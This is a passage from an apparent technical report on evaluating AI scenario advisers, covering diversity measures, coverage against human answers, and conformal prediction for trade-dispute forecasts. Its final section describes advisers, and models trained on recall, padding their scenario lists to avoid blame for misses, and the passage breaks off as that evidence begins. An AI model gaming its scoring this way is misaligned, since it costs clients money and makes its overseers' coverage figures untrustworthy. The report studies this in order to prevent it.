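In *Compote*, Castres Saint Martin, Calauzènes and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in a system that predicts which product a shopper will review next on Amazon. At first, every hypothesis learns from every case. Training then gradually shifts toward the winning hypothesis until it is the only one that learns. The system beat its rivals in three product categories. The researchers also compared it with models of the same size and traced the gain to this gradual shift.

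The resulting scenarios don't come with usable probabilities. In the same paper's analysis, if two products each have a probability above one divided by the number of scenarios, the best solution devotes one scenario to each product and gives that product a probability of 100% in it. Letzelter and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to train a separate output to estimate how often each scenario will be the closest.

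Even successful training drops rare outcomes, because the distance score rewards dropping them. Knoche and colleagues show a junction where a car was much more likely to go straight or turn right than to turn left. The model placed all its paths along the two likely routes and made each path very uncertain to allow for a left turn. An adviser trained this way could give a firm several versions of "the tariff stays" and no scenario with the import ban, so the firm should test it on past cases in which something unlikely happened.

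## Measuring how much the scenarios differ

If the tariff stays at 25%, a list with three versions of "the tariff stays" gets a hit, and so does the list "A, B or C". A single outcome therefore can't show that the first list was redundant. Average coverage can, but only after many questions. Suppose one adviser always lists A, B and C, and another always lists A, B and a second version of A. Their coverage is 80% and 65%, and it would take about 23 resolved questions for the difference to reach twice its standard error. That is a long wait if each question takes a year to resolve. Measuring how much the scenarios differ requires only the list, so the tester can do it on the day the adviser answers.

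Scenarios can be extremely repetitive. Kozachek (2023), in *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, asked OpenAI's models for scenarios about ecology in Europe in 2030, 2040 and 2050. GPT-3.5 gave the same sentence about renewable hydrogen for all three years. GPT-4 varied the wording but predicted each time that renewable hydrogen would become an established energy carrier. Those models are long out of date, but their answers show why scenarios should be checked for repetition.

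### Different words, different events, different plans

Scenarios can differ in their wording, in what happens, or in what the user should do about them. "Talks stall and the tariff stays" and "a court upholds the tariff" share few words but lead to the same outcome. A 25% tariff and a 35% tariff are different outcomes, but a firm may respond to both in the same way.

Most measures of diversity start from a distance or similarity between each pair of scenarios, and that choice determines which kind of difference they detect. Text embeddings respond to topic and wording, so opposite outcomes can have similar embeddings. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, found that no formula makes up for the wrong embedding. When they used one that captures writing style, the measures couldn't detect diversity of meaning. For a short list, it is safer to have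 a person or a language model decide which scenarios describe the same outcome.

### Four measures of a list

Suppose two scenarios have a similarity of 1 if they describe the same outcome and 0 if they don't, and the distance between them is 1 minus their similarity.

The most common measure is the mean pairwise distance, the average over all pairs in a list of n scenarios:

mean pairwise distance = Σ d(i, j) / (number of pairs)

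The mean distance between pairs of scenarios doesn't measure how many scenarios there are. Two completely different scenarios score 1, and so do six. The mean can also be higher for a list with duplicates. Suppose an adviser lists four tariff rates, and the distance between two rates is their gap in percentage points. The list 0, 0, 50, 50 has a mean distance of 33.3, while four evenly spaced rates from 0 to 50 have a mean distance of only 27.8.

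A tester can instead group similar scenarios into clusters and count the clusters. This is easy to explain, but the count depends on how similar two scenarios must be to share a cluster.

The Vendi score avoids that threshold. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers count the "effective number" of species in a population. The tester puts all the similarities into a table K, with one row and one column per scenario, divides every entry by n, and finds the eigenvalues λᵢ of the result:

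Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

When the scenarios form groups of exact paraphrases and the groups have nothing in common, each eigenvalue above zero is one group's share of the list. Two pairs of paraphrases give eigenvalues of ½ and ½, so the Vendi score is 2. The score also handles partial similarity. If the similarity of two tariff rates falls steadily from 1 when they are equal to 0 when they are 50 points apart, the evenly spaced rates score 2.7 and the duplicates score 2.

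The last measure is the determinant of the list's similarity table. It comes from determinantal point processes, which favor variety by drawing random subsets with probability proportional to this determinant. For two scenarios with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it is 1 if they have nothing in common and 0.19 if their similarity is 0.9. A single exact duplicate makes it zero, however varied the rest of the list is. Adding a scenario can never raise the determinant, so it can compare only lists of the same length.

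The table applies all four measures to the tariff dispute. The irrelevant scenario is that the supplier redesigns its logo.

| List | Mean pairwise distance | Clusters | Vendi score | Determinant | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 | 1 | 65% |
| A twice, B twice | 0.67 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 65% |
| A twice, B twice, new logo | 0.80 | 3 | 2.87 | 0 | 65% |
| A, B, C | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 | 1 | 80% |
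| D, E, F | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 | 1 | 20% |

The new logo raises three of the four measures without improving coverage of what could happen. The Vendi score rises to 2.87 instead of 3 because the three groups are uneven. It would reach 3 if the tester merged the paraphrases first. The last two rows show a more serious limitation. None of the measures distinguishes the three most likely outcomes from the three least likely, because none uses information about likelihood.

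### How well the measures work on real text

Su and colleagues compared 21 measures of diversity on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They separated diversity into variety (how many topics there are), balance (how evenly the sentences are spread over them) and disparity (how far apart the topics are). For each component, they built five sets that differed mainly in that respect and checked whether each measure ranked them correctly. Mean pairwise distance did much worse on these sentences than on simulated data, and they advise against it. The Vendi score had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the correct order, where 1 is perfect. The best measure, based on a network of similar sentences, reached 0.88. The logarithm of the determinant ranked disparity perfectly on simulated data, but its correlation fell to 0.24 on real sentences. No measure responded to only one component. Because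 the sets were so large, these results may not hold for a list of five scenarios.

A Vendi score also depends on how the tester measures similarity. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of website designs made with AI, reports a Vendi score of 12.0 for 73 sites. Counts based on clusters gave 6.0 or 8.0 for the same sites, and cropping the screenshots differently raised the Vendi score to as much as 16.3. A tester should fix the similarity measure in advance and use the score only for comparisons.

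*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes a family of variants of the formula. Low-order variants give more weight to rare items, while the infinite-order variant is the most sensitive to duplicates. For the list with the new logo, the score falls from nearly 3 at low order to 2.5 at infinite order. The paper recommends using a low order to measure diversity and the infinite order to detect duplication, along with a separate measure of quality.

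Friedman and Dieng also define a version of the score for items with probabilities. The six true probabilities in the tariff dispute give a score of 4.6, a useful measure of how open the question is. But an adviser could raise the score to 6 by giving every outcome the same probability, so rewarding high scores would reward dishonest probabilities.

### Counting answers that are worth having

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) defines difference in a way that is closer to what an adviser's client needs. Two answers are different if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot but new character names therefore doesn't count as different.

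They wrote or collected 1,100 requests with many good answers, such as "tell me a riddle", and sampled ten answers to each from 20 models. A small classifier, trained on 1,000 pairs that the researchers had labeled by hand, sorted the answers into groups. A second score, called utility, also considers quality. It assumes that after each answer the user has an 80% chance of asking for another, and it gives repeated answers nothing:

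utility = Σ 0.8ⁱ⁻¹ × (quality of answer i, or 0 if it repeats an earlier one) / Σ 0.8ⁱ⁻¹

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility was barely higher than 2.24, the score for a model that gave one perfect answer ten times. The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers, but its utility was low because many of them were poor. Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones in the same family.

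These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the table is weak evidence about current ones. The low counts are also uncertain, because the classifier agreed with people on only 79% of test pairs. If it wrongly separated 21% of equivalent pairs at random, ten versions of one answer would count as about two different answers. The ten answers were also independent samples, whereas an adviser writes its whole list at once and can avoid repeating itself. Zhang and colleagues found that showing a model its earlier answers and asking for a different one can increase variety. The definition is more useful to a tester than the scores are, because a client can apply it to a list of scenarios without computing embeddings.

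### How much of the human range models reach

A varied list can still leave out a whole region of possibilities, and finding what is missing requires comparing the list with something else. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, compare model answers with a large sample of human answers. They define "coverage" as the share of those human answers that have at least one model answer close to them in an embedding. This measure does not depend on what later happens.

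The researchers tested five open models on three tasks: thinking of uses for a rope, naming ten words as unrelated as possible, and writing a short Harry Potter story. They ran each model at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, for ten combinations in all. Since even people don't reproduce one another's full range, they also measured how much of the human sample a second human sample of the same size covered.

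| Share of human answers reached | Uses for a rope | Unrelated words | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model, temperature 0.3 | 21% | 22% | 40% |
| Average model, temperature 1.0 | 50% | 55% | 53% |
| Best single combination | 62% | 67% | 55% |
| All ten combinations, same number of answers | 56% | 68% | 54% |
| All ten combinations, ten times as many answers | 74% | 79% | 69% |
| Second human sample | 89% | 89% | 89% |

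Raising the temperature helped most on the two short tasks. It also produced more answers unlike any in the human sample, and the share of rope uses within the human range fell from 97% to 92%. With the total number of answers fixed, pooling models was no better than using the best single one on two of the tasks. Each added model reached fewer new human answers than the one before, and even with ten times as many answers, the models didn't match the second human sample. They fell furthest behind on unusual answers.

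Yang and colleagues also checked whether mean pairwise distance predicts this kind of coverage. Across the ten combinations, the correlation was 0.69 for rope uses and 0.66 for unrelated words but only 0.35 for stories, the task most like writing scenarios. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model is likely to have, so the size of the gap may not apply to today's advisers. The story comparison is also imperfect, because the human texts were excerpts from stories fans had written for one another, not responses to the researchers' prompt.

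The human baseline is worth copying. A tester could ask two groups of trade experts for scenarios about the same dispute, then compare how much of the first group's range the adviser and the second group each cover. The tester would learn which ideas the adviser missed without waiting for the dispute to end, though the experts could all overlook the same outcome.

### Difference as a change of plan

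For the importer, two scenarios are usefully different if preparing for the wrong one would be expensive. This can serve as a distance:

decision distance = ½ × (extra loss from planning for i if j happens + extra loss from planning for j if i happens)

The firm can buy a $300,000 stockpile, which would prevent a $10 million loss if imports are banned. If it plans for an unchanged tariff (A) and gets a ban (F), it loses $9.7 million more than it had to. If it plans for a ban and the tariff stays the same, it wastes $300,000. The distance between A and F is the average of these two losses, $5 million. The distance between A and C is zero, because the firm wouldn't buy the stockpile for either. The list "A, B or C" therefore leads to only one plan, while "A or F" leads to two, even though its coverage is just 44%. These results depend on which decisions the tester includes. The distance between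 A and C might be above zero if the firm also had to choose the length of a contract.

Robust decision making takes this idea further and looks for plans that hold up across many possible futures. In *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research*, Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte (2017) describe the method as a combination of scenario planning and powerful computing. One step, scenario discovery, starts with a proposed plan and works backward to the conditions that would make it fail. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, describes scenarios as the "vulnerabilities of policies".

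The analyst runs a simulation with many combinations of assumptions and marks the runs in which the plan does badly. An algorithm then looks for a simple description of those runs, such as "growth is above 0.5 and efficiency is below 0.4". The usual algorithm begins with all the runs and repeatedly removes the thin slice whose removal most increases the concentration of failures. ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, give the two standard measures of the resulting region. "Coverage" again has a special meaning:

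coverage = failures inside the region / all failures

density = failures inside the region / all runs inside the region

EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, repeats an analysis by Bryant and Robert Lempert, who helped develop the method at RAND. Of 882 runs, 89 were of interest. The first region the algorithm found contained 45 runs, all of interest, so its density was 100% and its coverage 51%. A region containing every run would have 100% coverage but only 10% density. Density thus penalizes a vague scenario much as the false-match rate does. The tutorial's region has the opposite fault, because describing it takes conditions on six variables. Ter Horst and colleagues cite advice to use no more than three or four regions, each based on two or three uncertainties.

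These percentages are shares of simulation runs, so they aren't probabilities unless the analyst has sampled the assumptions in proportion to how likely they are. The method also requires a simulation the client trusts, and few trade disputes have one.

### Choosing a small set

Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, point out that choosing scenarios only to maximize the distance between them may omit developments that the planners thought plausible. They look for the smallest set of scenarios that includes every listed development at least once. Among such sets, they prefer the one whose least consistent scenario is as consistent as possible. Their example for an electricity company has six uncertain factors, each with three or four possible developments. These can be combined in 1,728 ways, but four scenarios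 are in principle enough to include every development. Those four won't include every combination, so the planners still have to consider which combinations would be dangerous.

In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) selected scenarios that expose weaknesses in a plan and span a wide range of futures. They applied the method to infrastructure in three African river basins. Eker and Kwakkel (2018) chose scenarios for policy relevance and diversity, then used a computer to search for good plans for those scenarios. The resulting plans were more robust than those designed for a single reference scenario. The comparison supports using several well-chosen scenarios, but it doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of having more than one.

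Adding scenarios to a set doesn't always widen its range. In *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024) examined six major sets and found them fairly diverse, but with a trade-off between covering more possible futures and avoiding redundancy.

### What to report and what to reward

A tester can report the number of distinct outcomes and distinct plans next to the length of the list. A client who reads "five scenarios, two outcomes, one plan" can see that the list covers less than its length suggests. The Vendi score is a reasonable substitute when there are too many scenarios to sort by hand or when similarity is a matter of degree. The determinant is useful for flagging near-copies when the lists being compared are the same length. Mean pairwise distance isn't worth reporting because it can rank a list with duplicates above one whose scenarios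 all differ.

None of these measures should be a target on its own, because an adviser can raise any of them except the determinant by adding something irrelevant, and can get a perfect determinant with D, E and F. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) proposes a correction for quality. A simple form of it multiplies the score by the scenarios' average quality, but this may not be enough. If the four tariff scenarios each have a quality of 1 and the new logo has 0, the Vendi score falls from 2.87 to 2.30, which is still above the 2.00 the list scored without the logo. Decision distance is harder to inflate with trivia, but an adviser could still inflate it by inventing disasters.

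Coverage with a list cost is a better target because it already discourages redundant scenarios. If the firm wants to reward scenarios that would change its plans, it can use the dollar version of that score.

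## Guaranteeing coverage with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses an adviser's record on past cases to decide where its list of outcomes should stop, so its lists can reach a target such as 90% coverage even when its probabilities are wrong. A firm could instead tell the adviser to add outcomes, from most to least likely, until their probabilities add up to 90%, but this works only if the probabilities are right. An overconfident adviser would stop too early and miss the actual outcome in more than one case in ten.

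### Setting the cut-off from 99 past cases

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the cases that set the cut-off separate from those used to train the model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains how to apply it to any model. Suppose the importer has 99 resolved trade disputes that the adviser has never seen, each with the same six possible outcomes.

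1. The adviser gives its probabilities for each dispute.
2. The tester scores how badly the actual outcome fitted the adviser's answer. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the adviser gave to that outcome, so an outcome it rated at 70% scores 0.30 and one it rated at 5% scores 0.95.
3. The tester sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. On a new question, the list includes every outcome whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

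If the 90th smallest score is 0.93, the tariff dispute works out like this:

| Outcome | Adviser's probability | Score if it happens | On the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tariff unchanged | 40% | 0.60 | yes |
| B: lower tariff | 25% | 0.75 | yes |
| C: higher tariff | 15% | 0.85 | yes |
| D: free trade | 10% | 0.90 | yes |
| E: quota | 6% | 0.94 | no |
| F: import ban | 4% | 0.96 | no |

A list cost of 0.07 would produce the same list, but here the cut-off comes from the adviser's record. If the adviser had been overconfident, outcomes it thought unlikely would have happened more often, and the 90th smallest score might have been 0.98. The adviser would then have to list every outcome it rated at 2% or more, which here means all six.

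With n past cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If that position is greater than n, the list has to include everything. This happens with fewer than 9 past cases for a 90% target and fewer than 19 for a 95% target.

### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee is that

P(the outcome is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

provided that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves the probability of every sequence unchanged. This is a weaker condition than independence. According to *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007), two coin tosses are exchangeable if heads-then-tails is as likely as tails-then-heads. Suppose someone picks one of two differently bent coins without looking and tosses it twice. The tosses aren't independent, because the first gives a clue about which coin it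 is, but they are exchangeable.

The proof uses only the ranking of the scores, as *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (2022) shows formally. If the new dispute and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, so are their scores, and the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is at or below the cut-off and the actual outcome is on the list. Tied scores can only raise this probability.

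This argument holds even if the adviser is a bad forecaster. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) that a model that fits the data badly still gets its coverage, but with large sets. If the scores were random noise, the list would be a random selection of outcomes, long enough to reach the target. So when two advisers have the same coverage, the one with the shorter lists is the better forecaster.

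The 90% is also an average over all the sets of past cases the firm might have had. With one particular set of 99, the long-run coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 past cases, which typically narrows the range to between 88% and 92%.

### Average coverage and coverage on each question

The guarantee applies to marginal coverage, the average over questions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but might be wrong for every patient under 25. Similarly, if one question in ten is a serious dispute and the rest are routine tariff reviews, the importer's adviser could fail on every dispute and still have 90% coverage by succeeding on every review.

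The firm would prefer conditional coverage, which means coverage of at least 90% on each question, given what the adviser knows about it. No method can give a useful guarantee of this without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate a proof that, when the answer is a number and the facts about each case vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee must give ranges of infinite average length.

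Barber and colleagues also examine a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, they amount to at most 5% of it. They prove that no method can do much better than this without assumptions, so the weaker guarantee also leads to very wide ranges.

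The problem is easier if the tester names the groups in advance and sets a separate cut-off for each, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe. But each group then needs its own past cases. If the tester divides the 99 disputes into eleven types with nine cases each, the cut-off for each type will be the highest score among its nine cases.

The tester can also set a separate cut-off for each outcome, using the past disputes that ended that way. The list will then include an import ban in at least 90% of the disputes that end in one. The ordinary method doesn't ensure this, because its lists could omit every ban and still reach 90% coverage overall. But a usable cut-off requires at least nine past bans. If only 4% of disputes end in a ban, the firm would need about 225 past disputes to find nine.

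### Lists that meet the guarantee and tell the user nothing

An adviser can have 90% coverage even if none of its answers tell the firm anything. Suppose it lists all six outcomes on a randomly chosen 90% of questions and none on the rest. Its coverage is exactly 90%, and its conditional coverage is also 90% because the choice doesn't depend on the question.

The average length of the lists shows part of the problem. This adviser lists an average of 5.4 outcomes per question, while the list A to D reaches 90% in the tariff dispute with four. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, found a real case of valid but useless sets. They applied a standard conformal method to a small model predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The sets achieved 91.2% coverage but contained 847 tokens on average.

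Coverage by list length is another useful check. The everything-or-nothing adviser has 100% coverage on lists of six and zero on empty lists. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend grouping questions by set size and reporting the lowest coverage of any group.

This check can also expose problems in serious methods. The simple score used above tends to give too little coverage on hard questions and too much on easy ones. A common alternative, adaptive prediction sets, adds up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as likely as the one that happened, so B would score 0.65 in the tariff dispute. This method is supposed to give more even coverage, but *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) reports that, with a 90% target, its coverage was 97% on images for which it listed 101 to 1,000 labels. Coverage was too high on hard images and too low on easy ones. A report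 on a conformal adviser should therefore give overall coverage, coverage by list length, coverage by type of question and the average list length.

### When the adviser has to think of the outcomes

In the tariff dispute, somebody had already listed the six outcomes, so a high enough cut-off could include them all. An adviser that writes its own scenarios can include only the scenarios it produced. Suppose the tester collects a pool of scenarios from the adviser for each past question, and the pool contains an acceptable one for 85% of the questions. Even keeping the whole pool gives only 85% coverage, so no cut-off can reach 90%.

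A careless tester can hide this limit by leaving out past questions where the pool had no match. The cut-off then gives 90% coverage only on questions with a match. Kotla and Kotla show that, in general, the guarantee for all questions falls to (1 − α) times the share with a match. Here that is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%.

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) adapts conformal prediction to free text with a rule for when a model should stop producing answers. The model writes one answer at a time. The method discards an answer if its estimated quality is below one threshold or its similarity to an answer already kept is above a second, and it stops when a confidence score for the set reaches a third.

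To choose the thresholds, the program tries many combinations on past cases and keeps those that pass a statistical test of whether the miss rate is below the target. It then picks the one that best limits both the size of the set and the number of wasted samples. This guarantee is stricter than the standard one. In the experiments, it allowed only a 5% chance that the past cases would lead to thresholds with too high a miss rate. With 99 past cases and a 10% target, a single combination fixed in advance could have at most 4 misses and still pass, while the ordinary cut-off leaves out 9.

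Quach and colleagues tested this on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 answers per case. The average miss rate never exceeded the target. On trivia, stopping rules that used the model's own probabilities gave sets less than half the size of those produced by always taking a fixed number of answers. If too many cases have no acceptable answer among the first 20, no combination of thresholds passes the test and the program returns none. This is better than giving a false guarantee, but the user gets no list.

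They also prove that the guarantee still holds if the judge's matching rule is too strict on past cases, though true coverage may then be higher than promised. A lenient judge lowers the scores on past cases, which makes the lists too short, so coverage may fall below the promised level.

### Measuring the ceiling first

Li and colleagues, whose March 2026 paper appeared earlier for its matching rule, calculate the lowest miss rate that a tester can promise before setting any cut-off:

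minimum miss rate = past questions with no acceptable answer in the pool / (n + 1)

With 99 past questions and 15 failures, this is 15%. Their cut-off formula is slightly stricter. It adds one failure to allow for a miss on the new question, so the lowest usable target would be 16%. The gap shrinks as the number of past questions grows.

Tests of the method used six sets of 4,000 questions, including general knowledge, medicine and finance, and five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model gave 20 answers per question, and half of the questions were used to set the cut-off. Coverage usually fell short when the target miss rate was below the minimum, but stayed close to the target coverage or exceeded it when the rate was above the minimum. Drawing more answers lowered the minimum, but each additional answer helped less than the one before.

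Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, reports how low the ceiling can be. The paper's term for it is "matchability", the share of questions on which the correct answer matches something in the pool. Azizi's tests used 2,104 questions from six datasets. For each question, a model wrote five clarified versions and answered each of them ten times, and a program grouped the 50 answers by meaning. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a target of 90%:

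| Dataset | Correct answer in the pool | Coverage | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| OpenNQ | 70.0% | 70.0% | 1.20 |
| AmbigQA | 66.7% | 66.7% | 1.30 |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 |

Across three models and six datasets, coverage reached 90% in only 2 of the 18 combinations, and it equaled the ceiling in 16 of the 18. The lists averaged fewer than two answers even where coverage was worst, which suggests that the 50 samples mostly repeated one another. Using a model four times the size helped a little. The share of all questions with a correct answer in the pool rose from 61% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for Qwen3-32B.

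Azizi's response is to predict which questions a model can answer. A simple classifier looks at the question before the model has answered it, and the tester sets the cut-off using only the questions that the classifier accepts. Suppose the pool has no correct answer on a share ρ of the accepted questions. Coverage among them then satisfies

1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − ρ

The upper limit holds because the list must miss whenever the pool does. The lower limit allows for the worst case, in which all the pool's misses fall among the 90% of questions that the cut-off was supposed to cover. If ρ is 15%, a 90% target gives coverage between 75% and 85%.

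Average coverage was 74% on the accepted questions and 65% on all questions. As Azizi notes, these are different groups of questions, so the classifier only identified questions on which the lists were more reliable and didn't raise coverage on any given question. On PopQA, 19 of 20 evaluations still failed a check against the target.

### Adding "everything else" to the list

Another approach lets the adviser admit that the pool may be incomplete. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) adds the label "everything else" to a list when necessary, and counts it as a hit whenever the correct answer is missing from the pool. With this label, a list can meet any coverage target.

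Whether a list needs the label depends on the estimated chance that the model's next answer will be one it hasn't given before. This estimate, from earlier work by Good and Turing, is the number of answers that appeared exactly once divided by the number of samples. Suppose an adviser answers the tariff question 20 times. It predicts an unchanged tariff 12 times, a lower one 5 times, and a quota, a ban and free trade once each. Three answers appeared once, so the chance that the next answer will be new is about 3/20, or 15%.

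On a set of school mathematics problems with a 95% target, the method needed the label on 16% of questions. Quach and colleagues' method, which Noorani and colleagues extended to use the same label, needed it on 70%. The label can also inflate coverage. If lists with the label account for 16 of the 95 percentage points, the named answers may account for only 79.

Azizi got much worse results from Noorani and colleagues' rule on 29 combinations of models and datasets. With a 90% target, the rule added the label on 85% of questions, but the correct answer was missing in only 38% of those cases. Azizi's own detector added it on 46% of questions and was right in 57% of those cases. The Good–Turing estimate did little better than chance at identifying questions with a missing answer, probably because it measures what else the model might say. If a model gives the same wrong answer 50 times, the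 estimate is zero.

An adviser that uses the label "everything else" puts no number on the remaining outcomes, so a tester should report how often the named scenarios alone cover what happens, and how often the label appears.

These experiments used small or old models and questions whose answers were already known. They show that the ceiling exists and that a cut-off can't raise it, but not how high it would be for a current model answering questions about the future. The tester can measure this ceiling by asking the adviser for as many scenarios as it can produce on past questions and counting how often the actual outcome is among them.

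### Few questions, all different, in a changing world

The main objection to using conformal prediction for strategic advice is that the cases aren't exchangeable. Firms ask few strategic questions, the questions differ from one another, and the world changes between them. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that past scores must be representative of those the model will get in use, though the model itself doesn't have to be correct.

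Questions on different subjects, such as trade disputes, court rulings and elections, can still be exchangeable if the next question is a random draw from the same mixture. The guarantee then applies to the mixture as a whole, and coverage may be poor for trade disputes alone. But a firm doesn't draw its questions at random. It asks about whatever worries it this year, and those questions are probably harder than the ones in its archive.

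As in any test of a language model's forecasts, the past cases must also have been resolved after the model's training data ends, which rules out most archived cases. Otherwise the scores would be too low, and the lists on new questions would be too short. A new version of the model needs a new score cut-off, and its later training data rules out still more cases.

Change over time can undo the guarantee completely. Suppose the 99 disputes come from a calm decade, in which 10% of outcomes scored above the cut-off. If a trade war raises that share to 25%, coverage falls to 75%, and the method gives no warning before the misses occur. Smaller changes reduce coverage less. When Kotla and Kotla applied a cut-off set on reading questions to Wikipedia text, coverage fell only from 89.7% to 88.4%.

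### Methods for drifting data

If the tester knows how the mixture of questions has changed, they can restore the guarantee by weighting the past cases. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes this as the usual treatment of a known shift. Suppose 20% of the past disputes involved a large trading partner, but half of the coming ones will. Each past dispute with a large partner gets a weight of 2.5 (50/20), and each of the others gets 0.625 (50/80). The cut-off is then the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, counting the new case's weight as if its score were higher than all the others. The guarantee holds if the weights are right and disputes of each type still behave as they did before, which they would not in a trade war.

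When the nature of the change is unknown, the tester can give recent cases more weight. Coverage may still fall short of the target by an amount that depends on how much the old cases differ from the new one, which nobody can measure in advance. Weighting also reduces precision. If the firm has 20 disputes from each of the past five years and halves the weight with each year of age, the 100 cases give only as much precision as about 56 equally weighted ones.

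A third method adjusts the target after every result. Angelopoulos and colleagues devote a chapter to such online methods, including for sequences in which an adversary picks the outcomes. One simple rule is

next α = current α + 0.05 × (0.10 − miss)

where a miss counts as 1 and a hit as 0. Starting from 10%, a miss lowers α to 5.5%, which makes the next list longer. A hit raises it by half a point, so nine hits balance one miss.

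This rule guarantees a limit on misses without assuming exchangeability. Once α falls to zero or below, the list includes everything and can't miss, so α never goes below −4.5%. The number of misses can therefore exceed 10% of the number of questions by at most 2.9. The adviser can miss at most 12 times over 100 questions and at most 4 times over 20, whatever the outcomes.

The guarantee applies only to the average over time, so the misses can all come during a crisis, when the firm most needs a good list. An adviser can also average 90% by giving nine complete lists and then an empty one. The rule also relies on the adviser being able to list every possible outcome once α falls below zero. An adviser that writes its own scenarios can't do that, so it may keep missing. Slow feedback also delays corrections. If every question takes a year to resolve, the firm may have asked twenty more before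 the first miss lengthens a list.

Conformal prediction is therefore best suited to questions that a firm asks often and that resolve quickly, such as whether shipments will clear customs on time. For a rare trade dispute, the cut-off is still a reasonable way to correct an overconfident adviser, but the firm should treat the 90% as an estimate. It can test that estimate by setting the cut-off on the oldest 70 of its 99 disputes and measuring coverage on the latest 29. A random split would mix old and new cases and hide the effect of any drift.

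## Preventing padded lists

If an adviser is penalized only for missing outcomes, it does best by padding its list of scenarios. This is true of both a person worried about blame and a model trained on a score. A firm that demands 90% coverage will notice a missed outcome, but it is less likely to notice that half of the scenarios weren't worth reading.

### Two thresholds

Suppose the importer spends $12,000 to study and prepare for a scenario, and loses $100,000 if an outcome catches the firm unprepared. Assume for now that these figures are the same for all six outcomes. As in the earlier section on lists without probabilities, the firm wants a scenario listed when its probability exceeds $12,000 divided by $100,000, or 0.12.

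The adviser faces different costs. Writing one more scenario takes it almost no effort, say 1 point's worth, while a miss costs it 100 points of blame. It therefore lists a scenario when

p > adviser's cost of listing / blame for a miss = 1 / 100 = 0.01

| Outcome | Probability | Firm's gain from listing it | Adviser's gain from listing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tariff unchanged | 0.40 | $28,000 | 39 points |
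| B: lower tariff | 0.25 | $13,000 | 24 points |
| C: higher tariff | 0.15 | $3,000 | 14 points |
| D: free trade | 0.10 | −$2,000 | 9 points |
| E: quota | 0.06 | −$6,000 | 5 points |
| F: import ban | 0.04 | −$8,000 | 3 points |

The firm wants three scenarios and gets six. The last three lie between the two thresholds, and they cost the firm $16,000 per question. The adviser in this example knows the true probabilities, so a more knowledgeable model would pad the list just as much.

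The tester can close the gap by deducting another 11 points for each listed scenario, which raises the adviser's threshold for listing one to 12/100, or 0.12. This works only if the tester has accounted for everything the adviser loses by missing a scenario. If a miss also loses the adviser customers, and that loss is equivalent to another 300 points, the threshold falls to 12/400, or 0.03, and the adviser lists all six scenarios again. If the deduction is too large, the list becomes too short. At 29 extra points, the threshold is 0.30 and the adviser lists only A.

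### Models that learned to pad

Direct evidence comes from models trained on recall, the share of the correct items that an answer includes. Adding items to an answer never lowers its recall, but it can lower its precision, the share of the answer's items that are correct.

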